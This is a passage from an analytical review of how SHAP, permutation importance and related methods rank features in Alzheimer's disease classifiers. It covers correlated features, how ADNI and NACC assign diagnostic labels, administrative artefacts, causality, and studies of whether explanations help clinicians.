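| Decision tree | 1.00 | Medial temporal volumes | Medial temporal volumes |
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | Lower temporal volumes | Recall tests |
| XGBoost | 0.58 | Medial temporal volumes | Recall tests |
| Random forest | 0.53 | Medial temporal volumes | Recall tests |
| Polynomial SVM | 0.36 | Recall tests | Medial temporal volumes |
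| Radial SVM | 0.07 | Recall tests | Recall tests |

Tau does not reliably show whether SHAP and permutation importance agree about what matters most. In the radial SVM, the two rankings are almost uncorrelated, but both put the recall tests first. In logistic regression, they are strongly correlated but put different groups first.

This can happen because tau counts all 3,081 pairs of groups equally, and most of the groups probably matter very little. If two methods agreed perfectly on the ten most important groups but ranked the other 69 at random, the expected tau would be only about 0.24. A value of 0.07 could therefore reflect disagreement about dozens of nearly useless asymmetry measurements.

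The disagreement is more important for the random forest and XGBoost. In both, SHAP ranked the medial temporal volumes first, the lower temporal volumes second and the recall tests third, while permutation importance ranked the recall tests first. A doctor who saw only the SHAP chart would conclude that these models depend mainly on the brain scan, whereas the permutation chart would suggest that they depend mainly on a short memory test.

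Correlation between the groups could explain this. When a researcher shuffles the medial temporal volumes, the unshuffled lower temporal volumes can supply some of the same information. Few other features can replace story recall, so shuffling the recall tests lowers the model's performance more. SHAP also includes combinations of features without either set of volumes, so it would give the medial temporal group more credit. Shuffling all the temporal volumes together would test this explanation. Overfitting could also be the cause, and a comparison on held-out people would reveal it.

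Bloch and Friedrich conclude that the rankings agreed less for the grouped features than for the selected ones. That is true for the random forest and both SVMs, but XGBoost's tau rose from 0.41 to 0.58 and logistic regression's barely changed. The grouped analysis also used new models and ranked 79 groups instead of about a dozen features, so several things changed at once. The comparison doesn't include the 161 ungrouped features, so it can't show whether grouping made the methods agree more.

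Newer studies have not settled the question. Guillén and Frias-Martinez probably compared SHAP with the models' built-in importances. In *Machine learning and interpretability methods to investigate Alzheimer's disease* (2024), Bloch and Friedrich again grouped correlated volumes and applied SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, this time to models that distinguish cognitively normal people from people with AD. They compared the explanations with a map of brain shrinkage but reported no rank correlations between the methods.

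### The same memory test twice

An invented example shows why grouping can change a ranking. A model predicts how much a person will decline:

Score = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.7x₃

Here x₁ is poor immediate recall, x₂ is poor delayed recall and x₃ is shrinkage of the hippocampus. All three are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The values of x₁ and x₂ are identical for every person, and x₃ is independent of them. The model's weights are correct, and the loss is squared error.

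For a feature with weight *b*, permutation importance is then 2*b*² and mean absolute SHAP is about 0.80*b*. If the recall tests count as one feature, that feature's weight is 1.

| Method | Each recall test | Hippocampus | Both recall tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The hippocampus ranks first among the single features, but the two recall tests rank above it when taken as a pair. SHAP and permutation importance both show this reversal, so a reader who saw only that they agree on the single features would not learn that memory matters more to this model than brain volume.

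Both rankings are calculated correctly. The single-feature ranking measures how much the output depends on each column, and the grouped ranking measures how much it depends on memory. However, researchers often mistakenly use the single-feature ranking to draw conclusions about memory. The error grows when a measurement is split into more columns. With four identical recall tests, each with a weight of 0.25, mean absolute SHAP would be 0.20 per test and permutation importance only 0.125.

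In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose the rule that merging two redundant features should not change the explanation. For example, recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor seems important. They say SHAP breaks this rule, as it does here.

The order of the features is therefore no more reliable than the size of their scores. In their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease*, Taiyeb Khosroshahi, Morsali and colleagues (2025) advise SHAP users to focus on the order and not to assume that a higher score means a stronger effect. But when features are correlated, the order can depend on how many columns measure the same thing.

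Adding up the single scores partly solves the problem for SHAP. In this model, a person's SHAP values for the two recall tests add up to the value for the pair. The tests' single permutation importances add up to only 1.0, while the pair's importance is 2.0. A researcher has to shuffle the two tests together to find the pair's importance.

Redundant features can also make SHAP and permutation importance disagree. Suppose a model diagnoses AD when a person fails at least two of three memory tests, and the three results are always the same. Half of people fail all three, and the model is always right. Shuffling one test never changes the majority, so each test has a permutation importance of zero. For a person with AD, SHAP divides the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average prediction of 0.5 equally among the tests, so each receives 0.17. Shuffling all three tests together reduces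 accuracy to 0.5.

A random forest also combines many votes, so several correlated brain volumes could each rank low by permutation importance even though the forest would do badly if it lost all of them.

### Patients who could not exist

Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations that no real person has. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a table that records both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column means the model must make predictions for pregnant men. In Alzheimer's data, shuffling might produce a record of someone who remembers nothing of a story right after hearing it but nearly all of it later.

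Suppose the outcome depends only on immediate recall, but delayed recall is strongly correlated with it. Some trees in a random forest will split on delayed recall as a substitute. This hardly affects predictions for real people, whose two scores are similar. But shuffling can give a person with poor immediate recall a good delayed score. The model has learned nothing about such people, so its predictions for them are unreliable. The trees that split on delayed recall classify this person as healthy, which changes the prediction and makes delayed recall appear important although it has no effect on the outcome.

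Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with simulated data in which two features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome. The random forest learned the right pattern where data were plentiful, but its predictions depended on both features in the empty regions where one was high and the other low.

They also simulated an outcome that depended on ten features with known weights. When the features were independent, a linear model, a random forest and a neural network ranked them correctly. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked that pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. The linear model still ranked the features correctly, because it extends the same linear relationship into regions without data.

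Correlation can bias permutation importance in either direction. When several columns share a signal, each column's importance falls. But shuffling a column can also create combinations of values that no real person would have, and the model's predictions for those combinations can raise the column's importance.

Interventional SHAP has the same weakness because it also combines values from different people. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found an extreme case in data on house prices, where the average price was about 22.5 units. They fitted a linear regression with terms for pairs of features, which predicted the prices of real houses well. But for a house with a predicted price of 6, one feature had a SHAP value of 448. The calculation used artificial houses with predicted prices as low as −1,000.

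The size of the problem depends on the model. Borgonovo and colleagues found little effect in a random forest trained on the same houses. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price outside their range. An Alzheimer's classifier's probabilities must also stay between 0 and 1, which limits how extreme their SHAP values can be. Log-odds have no such limits, so SHAP values on that scale could be much more extreme.

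### Shuffling only among similar people

Conditional permutation avoids most of the impossible combinations. It changes a feature only in ways that are realistic given the person's other values. The version that Borgonovo and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Convert every feature to a standard bell-shaped scale, based on the order of people's values.
2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others.
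3. Shuffle only the differences between people's actual and predicted values.
4. Add the shuffled differences to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale.

A person with poor immediate recall would then receive a delayed-recall score typical of people with poor immediate recall. On the house-price regression, this reduced one feature's importance from about 220 to 0.72.

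Conditional permutation also changes what the importance means. Hooker and Mentch show that for a linear model it comes to

Conditional importance = 2*b*² × Var(*x* | other features)

The last term is the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. If two recall tests have a correlation of 0.9 and are unrelated to the other features, only 19% of each test's variance is left, so each keeps 19% of its ordinary permutation importance. If the tests are identical, both get zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model ignores memory.

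Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. Hooker and Mentch prefer conditional methods because they consider predictions for impossible people the more serious problem. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider it just as serious to underestimate correlated features. They point out that a correlation in the training data may not last. For example, if a new clinic scored delayed recall differently, the two tests would no longer match, and the model's predictions would change according to the full weight it gives delayed recall, which conditional importance would not have shown.

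Borgonovo and colleagues' method requires an extra model for every feature. For Bloch and Friedrich's full table, this means predicting each of 161 columns from the other 160, with data on only 719 ADNI participants. If those predictions are poor, the shuffled values will be unrealistic again. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that their method works when the bell-shaped scales describe all the relationships between features. That assumption is doubtful for an ApoE4 count, which has only three values.

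Zhu and Apley propose a measure that avoids these extra models. It changes a feature in small steps, starting from real people, and adds up the changes in the model's output. The small steps keep the artificial people close to real ones, which addresses the problem of impossible patients. For a linear model, the result is the variance of the feature's own term. In the three-feature example, this would be 0.25 for each recall test and 0.49 for the hippocampus, so the hippocampus would still rank above each recall test.

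### Conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP also avoids impossible patients, but it can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores. If the three-feature model put all its recall weight on the immediate test, conditional SHAP would still assign 0.40 to each recall test. It is therefore a bad choice for a hospital that wants to know whether it can stop recording delayed recall without changing the model's output. Zhu and Apley say that any measure of this kind should assign zero importance to unused features.

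Conditional SHAP is also hard to estimate. Few people in a cohort will closely match a patient on eight or ten features, so the results depend on assumptions about how the features are jointly distributed.

The conditional version doesn't necessarily give a stable ranking either. Caraker and colleagues prove that their impossibility result still applies when the correlated features have equal causal effects. Which feature ranks first is then a matter of chance, since there is no real difference between them.

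### Training the model again without a feature

Leave-one-covariate-out retrains the model with one column removed and makes predictions only for real people, so it avoids impossible combinations of values. A variant called permute-and-relearn shuffles the column before training, which makes the feature useless but keeps the number of columns the same.

Hooker and Mentch show that, for linear models, these methods and conditional permutation rank features in the same order. In the three-feature example, removing either recall test leaves the squared error unchanged, because its weight can shift to the other test. Removing hippocampal volume raises the error by 0.49, and removing both recall tests raises it by 1.0.

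| Removed before retraining | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Immediate recall | 0 |
| Delayed recall | 0 |
| Hippocampus | 0.49 |
| Both recall tests | 1.0 |

A clinic could safely drop either recall test, but dropping both because each has an importance of zero would be a serious mistake. According to Hooker and Mentch, the most reliable way to detect this problem is to remove pairs of features and retrain the model.

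The choice of method can also matter in real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low by permute-and-relearn, probably because other features carry much of the same information. They warn that someone selecting features by the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature instead of the year and ended up with a worse model.

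The time needed to retrain a model without each feature depends on whether the researcher also tunes the new models. Bloch and Friedrich's random forest took under six seconds to train, so retraining it twelve times, leaving out a different feature each time, would take about a minute, compared with the 54 minutes they needed for permutation importance. But they had chosen the forest's settings by testing 35 combinations, with 100 training runs for each. At the same speed, repeating that search would take about five and a half hours per feature.

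Retraining also tells a hospital little about a classifier it has already bought.

### Choosing the groups

The simplest remedy for features that measure the same thing is to shuffle them as a group. This needs no retraining and no model of how the features vary, and it takes fewer shuffles than permuting each feature separately. Combinations of values within a group remain realistic because its features are shuffled together, but impossible combinations can still occur across groups.

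Measuring importance by group doesn't show whether the model relies on the hippocampus or the amygdala, which could matter to someone studying the disease. The result also depends on how the researcher defines the groups. A higher correlation threshold would split some of Bloch and Friedrich's groups, and a lower one would merge others, perhaps including the two sets of temporal volumes that SHAP ranked above the recall tests. Large groups also have an advantage, since a group of ten volumes can outrank a single test even if each volume contributes little.

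Researchers could reduce this problem by defining the groups on clinical grounds before calculating importances. Story recall could form one group and the medial temporal volumes another, whatever their exact correlations. They could then repeat the analysis with a few other thresholds. If the recall tests rank first under one threshold and third under the next, the data don't support a firm conclusion about which matters more.

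### When the order changes with the random seed

These methods all explain one fitted model, or compare it with one other, but correlated features can also swap ranks when the model is retrained. The effect depends on the type of model. Caraker and colleagues show that, in an idealised model of gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree selects receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much attribution as an equally useful feature, where ρ is the correlation between the two. This ratio is about 2 at a correlation of 0.7 and about 5 at 0.9. Random forests divide attribution more evenly, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

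Bloch and Friedrich explained a single fitted model of each type, so it isn't clear how much their XGBoost rankings would change with a new seed. Such changes seem common, since Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

They propose a test to decide whether one feature really ranks above another. A researcher trains at least five models with different seeds and calculates

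Z = average difference in importance / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

where M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, the order is unreliable. Suppose that delayed recall beats immediate recall by 0.01 on average over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Z is then 0.01/(0.04/5), or 1.25, so the researcher should report the two tests as tied.

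## What an agreed ranking says about the disease

A classifier can predict an Alzheimer's diagnosis well by learning how clinicians assign it, or how researchers recruited and tested the participants, without learning anything new about the disease. SHAP and permutation importance would both rank the features behind these predictions highly because the model does use them. Their agreement therefore doesn't show why a feature predicts the label. Finding that out requires knowing how each cohort's labels and features were produced.

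### How ADNI and NACC assign the labels

ADNI places participants in a diagnostic group when they enrol. According to ADNI's *Study Cohort Information*, this decision is based on the CDR, the MMSE and delayed story recall, and the cutoffs have changed over the years. The table gives the general CDR requirements.

| Group | Overall CDR | CDR memory rating |
|---|---|---|
| CN | 0 | 0 |
| MCI | 0.5 | At least 0.5 |
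| AD | 0.5 or 1 | No stated requirement |

Clinicians' judgment also counts, as ADNI's *Diagnostic Cohorts* explains, so the scores don't determine the label completely.

The recall cutoffs depend on education. In its second phase, ADNI required cognitively normal participants to score at least 9 if they had 16 or more years of education, 5 if they had 8 to 15 years, and 3 if they had fewer. A score of 6 was high enough for someone with 12 years of education but too low for someone with 16. A model could learn to use recall and education together in this way, and both explanation methods would then give education some importance because of the enrolment rule.

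ADNI also screens out people whose dementia probably has another cause, such as Parkinson's disease. A model trained on its data isn't trained to distinguish Alzheimer's from those diseases, so a high rank for hippocampal volume doesn't show that hippocampal shrinkage is specific to Alzheimer's.

NACC's rule is looser. Its *Form D1* (2015), on which clinicians record the diagnosis, defines normal cognition as normal behaviour with an overall CDR of 0, normal cognitive test results, or both. For dementia, the symptoms must interfere with work or usual activities, which the FAQ measures. In *Mini Mental State Examination and Logical Memory scores*, a study of 23,438 NACC participants, the average CDR was 0.05 for normal cognition, 0.46 for MCI and 1.02 for AD. NACC notes that a few participants have a dementia diagnosis but a CDR of 0, possibly because different clinicians completed the two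 forms.

All eight clinical features in Guillén and Frias-Martinez's models come from the CDR and the FAQ. The researchers name only one variable as the source of their labels, which records how impaired a person is, not what caused the impairment. NACC advises combining it with a second variable to select people with Alzheimer's dementia. If Guillén and Frias-Martinez didn't, their AD group includes people with other dementias, and their rankings describe dementia in general.

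### A model that recovers the enrolment rule

Hashmi (2026), in *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease Using Explainable Machine Learning on Clinical Biomarkers*, trained XGBoost to separate CN, MCI and AD in 1,641 ADNI participants. The features were age, sex, education, MMSE, FAQ, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA, another short test), the overall CDR, and the CDR Sum of Boxes, which adds up the ratings for six areas. On 247 held-out participants, the model was 94.3% accurate and had a macro AUC (the average from comparing each group with the other two) of 0.982.

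Overall CDR averaged 0.0 in the CN group, with a standard deviation of 0.0, and 0.5 in the MCI group, so a single cutoff on this feature separates healthy people from nearly everyone else. The table shows the top three features for each group by mean absolute SHAP.

| Rank | CN | MCI | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall CDR (2.22) | Overall CDR (1.42) | CDR Sum of Boxes (1.12) |
| 2 | CDR Sum of Boxes (0.64) | MMSE (0.46) | MMSE (0.94) |
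| 3 | FAQ (0.13) | CDR Sum of Boxes (0.32) | FAQ (0.33) |

This pattern closely follows ADNI's rule. Only CN participants must have an overall CDR of 0, so that score identifies them. Both MCI and AD participants can have a rating of 0.5, so the model needs more detailed scores to recognise AD, and the overall CDR ranks only fifth for that class.

Hashmi regards the rankings as support for the model's clinical validity and suggests that the overall CDR alone may be enough to decide which primary care patients need a specialist. The data can't support either claim, because the CDR helped to decide which group each participant was in. The data also can't show that brain scans and genes add little to clinical scores, because no feature can add much to a score that nearly determines the label.

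Permutation importance would probably have agreed with SHAP. For example, a simpler model might output 1 (CN) when the CDR is 0, and 0 (not CN) otherwise. If that model were always right, shuffling the CDR in Hashmi's sample, where 37% of people are CN, would lower its accuracy by 0.47. The mean absolute SHAP value of the CDR would also be 0.47, and both methods would give every other feature an importance of zero. The two rankings would match exactly, even though the model had learned only one of ADNI's enrolment criteria.

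### Leaving out the circular features

Bloch and Friedrich left out the CDR, the most circular feature, but some of their models included the MMSE and story recall, which are also part of ADNI's diagnostic rule. This is probably why their single decision tree separated CN from AD perfectly. The ranking of brain volumes in their models without cognitive scores is better evidence about the disease, because ADNI didn't use the volumes to set the labels.

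Classifying three groups without cognitive scores is much harder. *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) obtained a macro AUC of 0.791 from brain-region measurements and blood markers. The AUC was 0.922 for AD but only 0.648 for MCI. The participants and models may also differ from Hashmi's, so the missing CDR may not explain the whole gap between 0.791 and 0.982.

The less accurate model is more informative about biology. When its brain-region features were ranked one at a time, a measure of tau in regions typical of Alzheimer's came first in all five training samples. The amygdala and other medial temporal regions were also selected every time. This ranking used neither SHAP nor permutation importance, but it matches other research on where the disease damages the brain.

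Circularity is weaker when a model predicts progression. In Bloch and Friedrich's ADNI data, the stable and progressive MCI groups both had an average CDR of 0.5 at the first visit, with almost no variation, so the enrolment rule couldn't separate them. But clinicians use similar tests to diagnose dementia later. Someone with poor recall now will probably have poor recall in two years, and the later score will contribute to the diagnosis. Guillén and Frias-Martinez accept that their forecasts depend mainly on how impaired people already were. Recall can therefore be useful for predicting decline even if its high rank reveals little about the cause.

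### Columns that record how researchers gathered the data

One group of administrative columns in Guillén and Frias-Martinez's models comes from the "packet" variable, which they describe as the study protocol version. According to ATRI Biostats' *uds_ftldlbd*, which documents a copy of the NACC data, "packet" shows whether a visit was the first or a follow-up and whether it was by telephone. A separate column gives the version.

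A telephone visit can be a clue to the diagnosis. NACC explains that someone who knows the participant completes the visit when the participant can't attend in person, which is probably more common in advanced dementia. But NACC's *Coding Guidebook for Telephone Initial Visit Packet* (2020) also lists the COVID pandemic as a reason for telephone visits, so the link between these visits and dementia may have changed in 2020 without any change in the disease.

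Another column, which Guillén and Frias-Martinez call a clinical evaluation, concerns the language of the MoCA. Its value of 4.0 is probably NACC's code −4 without the minus sign, which can mean that the version of the forms in use didn't collect the information. Since NACC introduced the MoCA in the third version, the column may mainly show when a visit took place.

The columns labelled as genetic show which participants have genetic data available elsewhere, as NACC's *Genetic and Genomic Data* confirms. The columns themselves contain no genes. Guillén and Frias-Martinez say that one of them indicates whether a person has known risk variants, but its values are codes for datasets, such as "ng00022". For example, NCRAD, a national repository for Alzheimer's samples, lists NG00053 as a set of summary results, and the NGI Center at Washington University lists NG00067 as sequencing data from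 1,051 people. NACC also records the *APOE* genotype of most participants, but the study's feature lists don't include it.

The table shows how much of the total absolute SHAP came from these two groups of columns.

| Model | Packet, diagnosis | "Genetic", diagnosis | Packet, prognosis | "Genetic", prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN vs AD | 8% | 16% | 0% | 15% |
| CN vs MCI | 0% | 14% | 0% | 19% |
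| MCI vs AD | 6% | 25% | 0% | 33% |
| Three groups | 7% | 22% | 0% | 35% |

Guillén and Frias-Martinez conclude that genetic and administrative information becomes more useful for long-term prediction, but the packet share falls to zero, and the rise in the "genetic" share gives no information about the effects of genes.

The dataset codes may predict diagnosis because genetic studies choose their participants partly by diagnosis. OmicsDI, a catalogue of biological data, describes a study that accepted some participants only if they had no MCI, and that processed samples from Alzheimer's centres in separate batches.

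The codes may also reflect diagnoses made after the first visit, because a laboratory could have selected someone's sample years later, when the diagnosis was known. If the data file attaches the code to every visit, a model that predicts the outcome from the first visit uses information that no clinic would have had at the time. This could be why the "genetic" share is larger for prognosis in three of the four comparisons.

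Guillén and Frias-Martinez acknowledge that the packet codes are "administrative artifacts", and that their stable ranks reflect consistent data collection, not necessarily clinical relevance. The same is true of the dataset codes. Testing on held-out NACC participants wouldn't expose the problem, because the same recruitment and visit procedures apply to them. Training a model on the administrative columns alone would be a more useful check. If it predicts the diagnosis better than chance, the columns should be removed before anyone interprets the ranking.

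Missing values can have a similar effect. The MoCA score was missing for 59% of Hashmi's participants because ADNI didn't use the test in its first phase. Hashmi replaced the missing scores with the median, so a tree can identify many early participants by that one value. The MoCA ranked fifth for CN, and part of its importance could come from when people enrolled.

### The 2,149-patient table

A widely used table of 2,149 patient records on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, is reportedly synthetic, meaning that a computer program generated the records. If so, an explanation of a model trained on it can at best recover the program's rules. For example, if SHAP and permutation importance both ranked memory complaints first, that would show that the program linked those complaints to the diagnosis, but it would not be evidence about real patients, however many models gave the same result.

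High accuracy doesn't show that data are real. Hashmi cites a 2025 model that reached 93.9% on Kaggle data of unknown origin, almost the same as Hashmi's own 94.3% on ADNI. Synthetic data can still help test explanation methods, but only if the creator publishes the rules used to generate them, so that researchers know which features should rank highest.

### Why youth raised the predicted risk

In Bloch and Friedrich's work on progression from MCI, being younger raised the predicted risk, although dementia becomes more common with age. The explanation for the 85-year-old participant showed the same pattern. Permutation importance couldn't have revealed the direction of this effect, so the two methods could agree on the rank of age even if the model used it in the opposite way from what a doctor would expect.

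Recruitment is one possible cause. ADNI designed its cohort to resemble drug-trial participants, not the general population. In Bloch and Friedrich's sample, the CN group averaged 74.2 years and the AD group 75.0, compared with 68.3 and 75.6 in OASIS-3. They also describe models, trained on a European survey of about 85,000 people, in which age was the most important risk factor. The age gap varies even within ADNI. Hashmi's CN participants averaged 66.2 years, seven years below the AD group. Similar ages in the two groups can hide the effect of age, but they don't by themselves reverse it.

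Studying only people with MCI can reverse the association between age and Alzheimer's pathology. Suppose that 10% of people in their sixties have the pathology and 5% have memory problems from another cause, while both figures are 30% for people in their eighties. Suppose also that the two are independent within each age group, and that anyone with either has MCI. The pathology is then three times as common in the older group. But among people with MCI, it is present in 69% of the younger group and only 59% of the older group, because older people's memory problems more often have another cause.

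The effect could also be real. *Rates of Decline in Alzheimer Disease Decrease with Age*, a study of 723 ADNI participants, reports that younger patients decline faster. If so, more of them will progress during a study that lasts a few years.

However, both explanations imply that younger people with MCI progress more often, so the progressive group should be younger. In Bloch and Friedrich's data it was slightly older, averaging 74.0 years compared with 73.2 for the stable group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the reversal appears only when the model also knows a person's brain volumes and memory scores.

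Correlated features can produce that result. Suppose the expected hippocampal volume of a healthy person is 7.0 cubic centimetres at age 65 and 6.2 at age 85. A volume of 6.0 is then 1.0 below normal at 65 but only 0.2 below at 85. A good model would assign the 65-year-old a higher risk, even if youth protects against the disease. Researchers could test this explanation by training a model on age alone, then adding the brain volumes and memory scores in turn to see when the direction of age's effect changes.

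### Important features and causes

SHAP and permutation importance measure what happens when someone changes a model's inputs. A causal effect is how the disease would change if someone changed what an input measures. If a patient memorised the story used in the recall test, the score would improve and the predicted risk would fall, but the disease would continue as before.

A ranking can even reverse the causal order. Suppose that ApoE4 contributes to brain damage, which causes both poor recall and dementia. If the recall score measures the damage perfectly, the best model uses only that score, so SHAP and permutation importance would both rank recall first and give ApoE4 zero. Yet raising recall scores by practice would not prevent dementia, whereas blocking the effect of ApoE4 would prevent some cases.

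Even with circular features removed, an importance ranking doesn't distinguish causes from consequences. Hippocampal shrinkage isn't part of ADNI's rule, but it could be a consequence of the disease, a cause of later symptoms, or both, and a classifier could use it equally well in each case. Hashmi acknowledges that SHAP values "reflect statistical associations rather than causal mechanisms". Estimating a causal effect requires an experiment, such as a drug trial, or explicit assumptions about which variables affect which. A ranking can suggest what to test, but it doesn't supply those assumptions.

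### Other cohorts and other labels

Testing a model on another cohort can show whether it relies on features that depend on local procedures. Bloch and Friedrich report that their models for separating CN from AD transferred successfully to AIBL and OASIS-3, which makes it less likely that the models relied on something peculiar to ADNI, such as its scanners.

But an external cohort may share the original cohort's labelling rule. ADNI, AIBL and OASIS-3 all used the same clinical criteria for probable Alzheimer's, and the average CDR of their AD groups was 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. A model that relied on the CDR could therefore perform well and have the same top feature in all three. Brima and colleagues found that the MMSE ranked first in both ADNI and OASIS-3, but this finding has a similar weakness because the MMSE is part of ADNI's entry criteria.

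A cohort with a different rule provides a stronger test. The 19 people with MCI in OASIS-3 had an average CDR of 0.3, so at least 30% of them must have had a rating of 0. A model that had learned from ADNI that a CDR of 0 means normal cognition would misclassify those with a rating of 0. Hashmi's study has no such test. It calls its evaluation external validation, but the 247 test participants were a random 15% of the same ADNI sample.

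Researchers could also replace the clinical label with an amyloid scan or an autopsy result. NACC has autopsy data for participants who consented and have died, and it suggests restricting such studies to people whose last clinical assessment was within a year or two of death. Researchers could train the same type of model on each label and compare the rankings. If a feature ranks highly only for the clinical label, it probably reflects how clinicians make the diagnosis. The CDR might keep some of its importance with the new label, because brain pathology impairs people.

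Neither Hashmi nor Guillén and Frias-Martinez made this comparison. It would have its own limits, since people who consent to an autopsy may differ from other patients. Researchers would also have to keep the biomarker that defines the label out of the features to avoid a new circularity.

Bloch and Friedrich describe an earlier ADNI study that kept clinical labels but used only biological features. It covered 405 people and included amyloid scans, tau in cerebrospinal fluid, and scans of brain structure and metabolism. A random forest's importance scores were higher for amyloid and tau in the early stages of the disease and for signs of nerve-cell damage in the later stages. SHAP and a second tree-based algorithm gave the same pattern.

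Agreement is more informative in that study than in Hashmi's because none of the features was used to set the labels, and the ranking matches the order in which these changes are thought to occur. The models also made errors, as one would expect when the features don't contain the diagnosis. Their accuracy was 73% for CN against MCI and 90% for CN against AD.

### Planting effects with known sizes

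Researchers can also create data in which they know the right ranking. They keep the real features and their correlations, but replace the diagnosis with an artificial one that depends on a few chosen features, such as hippocampal volume and the ApoE4 count. They train a model on this data and check whether SHAP and permutation importance rank those features first. To imitate a data-collection artefact, they could add a column for the clinic and assign most of the AD cases to one clinic.

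In an abstract published in *Alzheimer's & Dementia*, Murad, Miao and Thakuri (2025) combined SHAP with a deep-learning model that predicts MMSE scores from regional brain volumes. They tested the method on 1,108 semi-simulated and 668 real MRI records, and report that it identified the main regions related to cognition and disease severity. The study is only indirect evidence about diagnostic classifiers, because the model predicted a test score.

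A similar experiment with both SHAP and permutation importance could directly test whether their agreement is evidence that they are right. Researchers would plant different effects in many copies of the data and record how often the top-ranked feature was correct when the methods agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement would be a useful sign that the methods had found the planted effect if the top-ranked feature was correct 90% of the time when they agreed and 60% when they disagreed, but not if both figures were 75%.

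## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping a doctor. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing clinicians' decisions on similar cases with and without them. Most of these experiments used medical images or written explanations, not SHAP charts. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a 2024 systematic review, includes only three studies of tabular data. None of the experiments below used permutation importance, which can't explain a model's prediction for an individual patient.

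### Following advice, feeling confident and relying on it wisely

Papers use the word "trust" for following a model's advice, for feeling confident, and for relying on the model only when it is right. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured these separately. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, which they calculate as the weight of advice:

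Weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of progressing to dementia at 40%, sees that the model puts it at 80%, and changes their own estimate to 70%. The weight of advice is (40 − 70)/(40 − 80), or 0.75. A doctor who ignored the model would score 0, and one who adopted its estimate would score 1.

A high weight isn't necessarily good. Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate if a clinician moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's own, and doesn't when it is further away. By this definition, the doctor was right to move if the patient progresses, and relied on the model too much if the patient doesn't. But two in ten patients with a true risk of 80% will not progress, so a study of risk estimates has to average over many patients.

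In one experiment, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, then with explanations as well. The model's estimates reduced the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but not significantly. Reliance, appropriate reliance and stated trust in the model didn't change significantly either, though the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5.

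With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Every clinician saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

Clinicians also gain little from a model if they trust it mainly when it confirms their existing opinion. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust scores by 17.5%, but the scores averaged 7.55 when the clinician agreed with the model and 4.8 when they disagreed. Trust was almost identical for the model's high-confidence (6.95) and low-confidence (6.96) predictions.

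### Explanations of right and wrong predictions

Regulators have called for explanations partly in the hope that clinicians will use them to spot a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing problems. Each saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions and some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

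Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Adding explanations to the biased model therefore improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, which is consistent with either no effect or a useful one.

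A SHAP chart might expose some kinds of bias more clearly than an image does. If a dementia model relied on whether a visit was by telephone, the chart would show that feature, and a doctor could object to it. A bias in how the model uses recall scores would be harder to see, because recall should rank near the top of the chart anyway.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues found in *AI Transparency Paradox* that explanations made wrong advice more harmful. They gave 257 medical students 15 cases each, with advice from a language model that was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The students seem to have found advice more convincing when it was explained, whether it was right or wrong.

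The paper gives the net effect as +3.2 points, but that is roughly the gain from the cases the model got right (0.734 × 4.3). Subtracting the loss from the cases it got wrong (0.266 × 4.6) leaves about 1.9 points. With effects of this size, explanations would help on average only if the model were right more than 52% of the time. Bloch and Friedrich's best model for separating CN from MCI was 55% accurate on OASIS-3, so the expected benefit there would be only 0.3 points. The real effect could differ, since the students were diagnosing other conditions.

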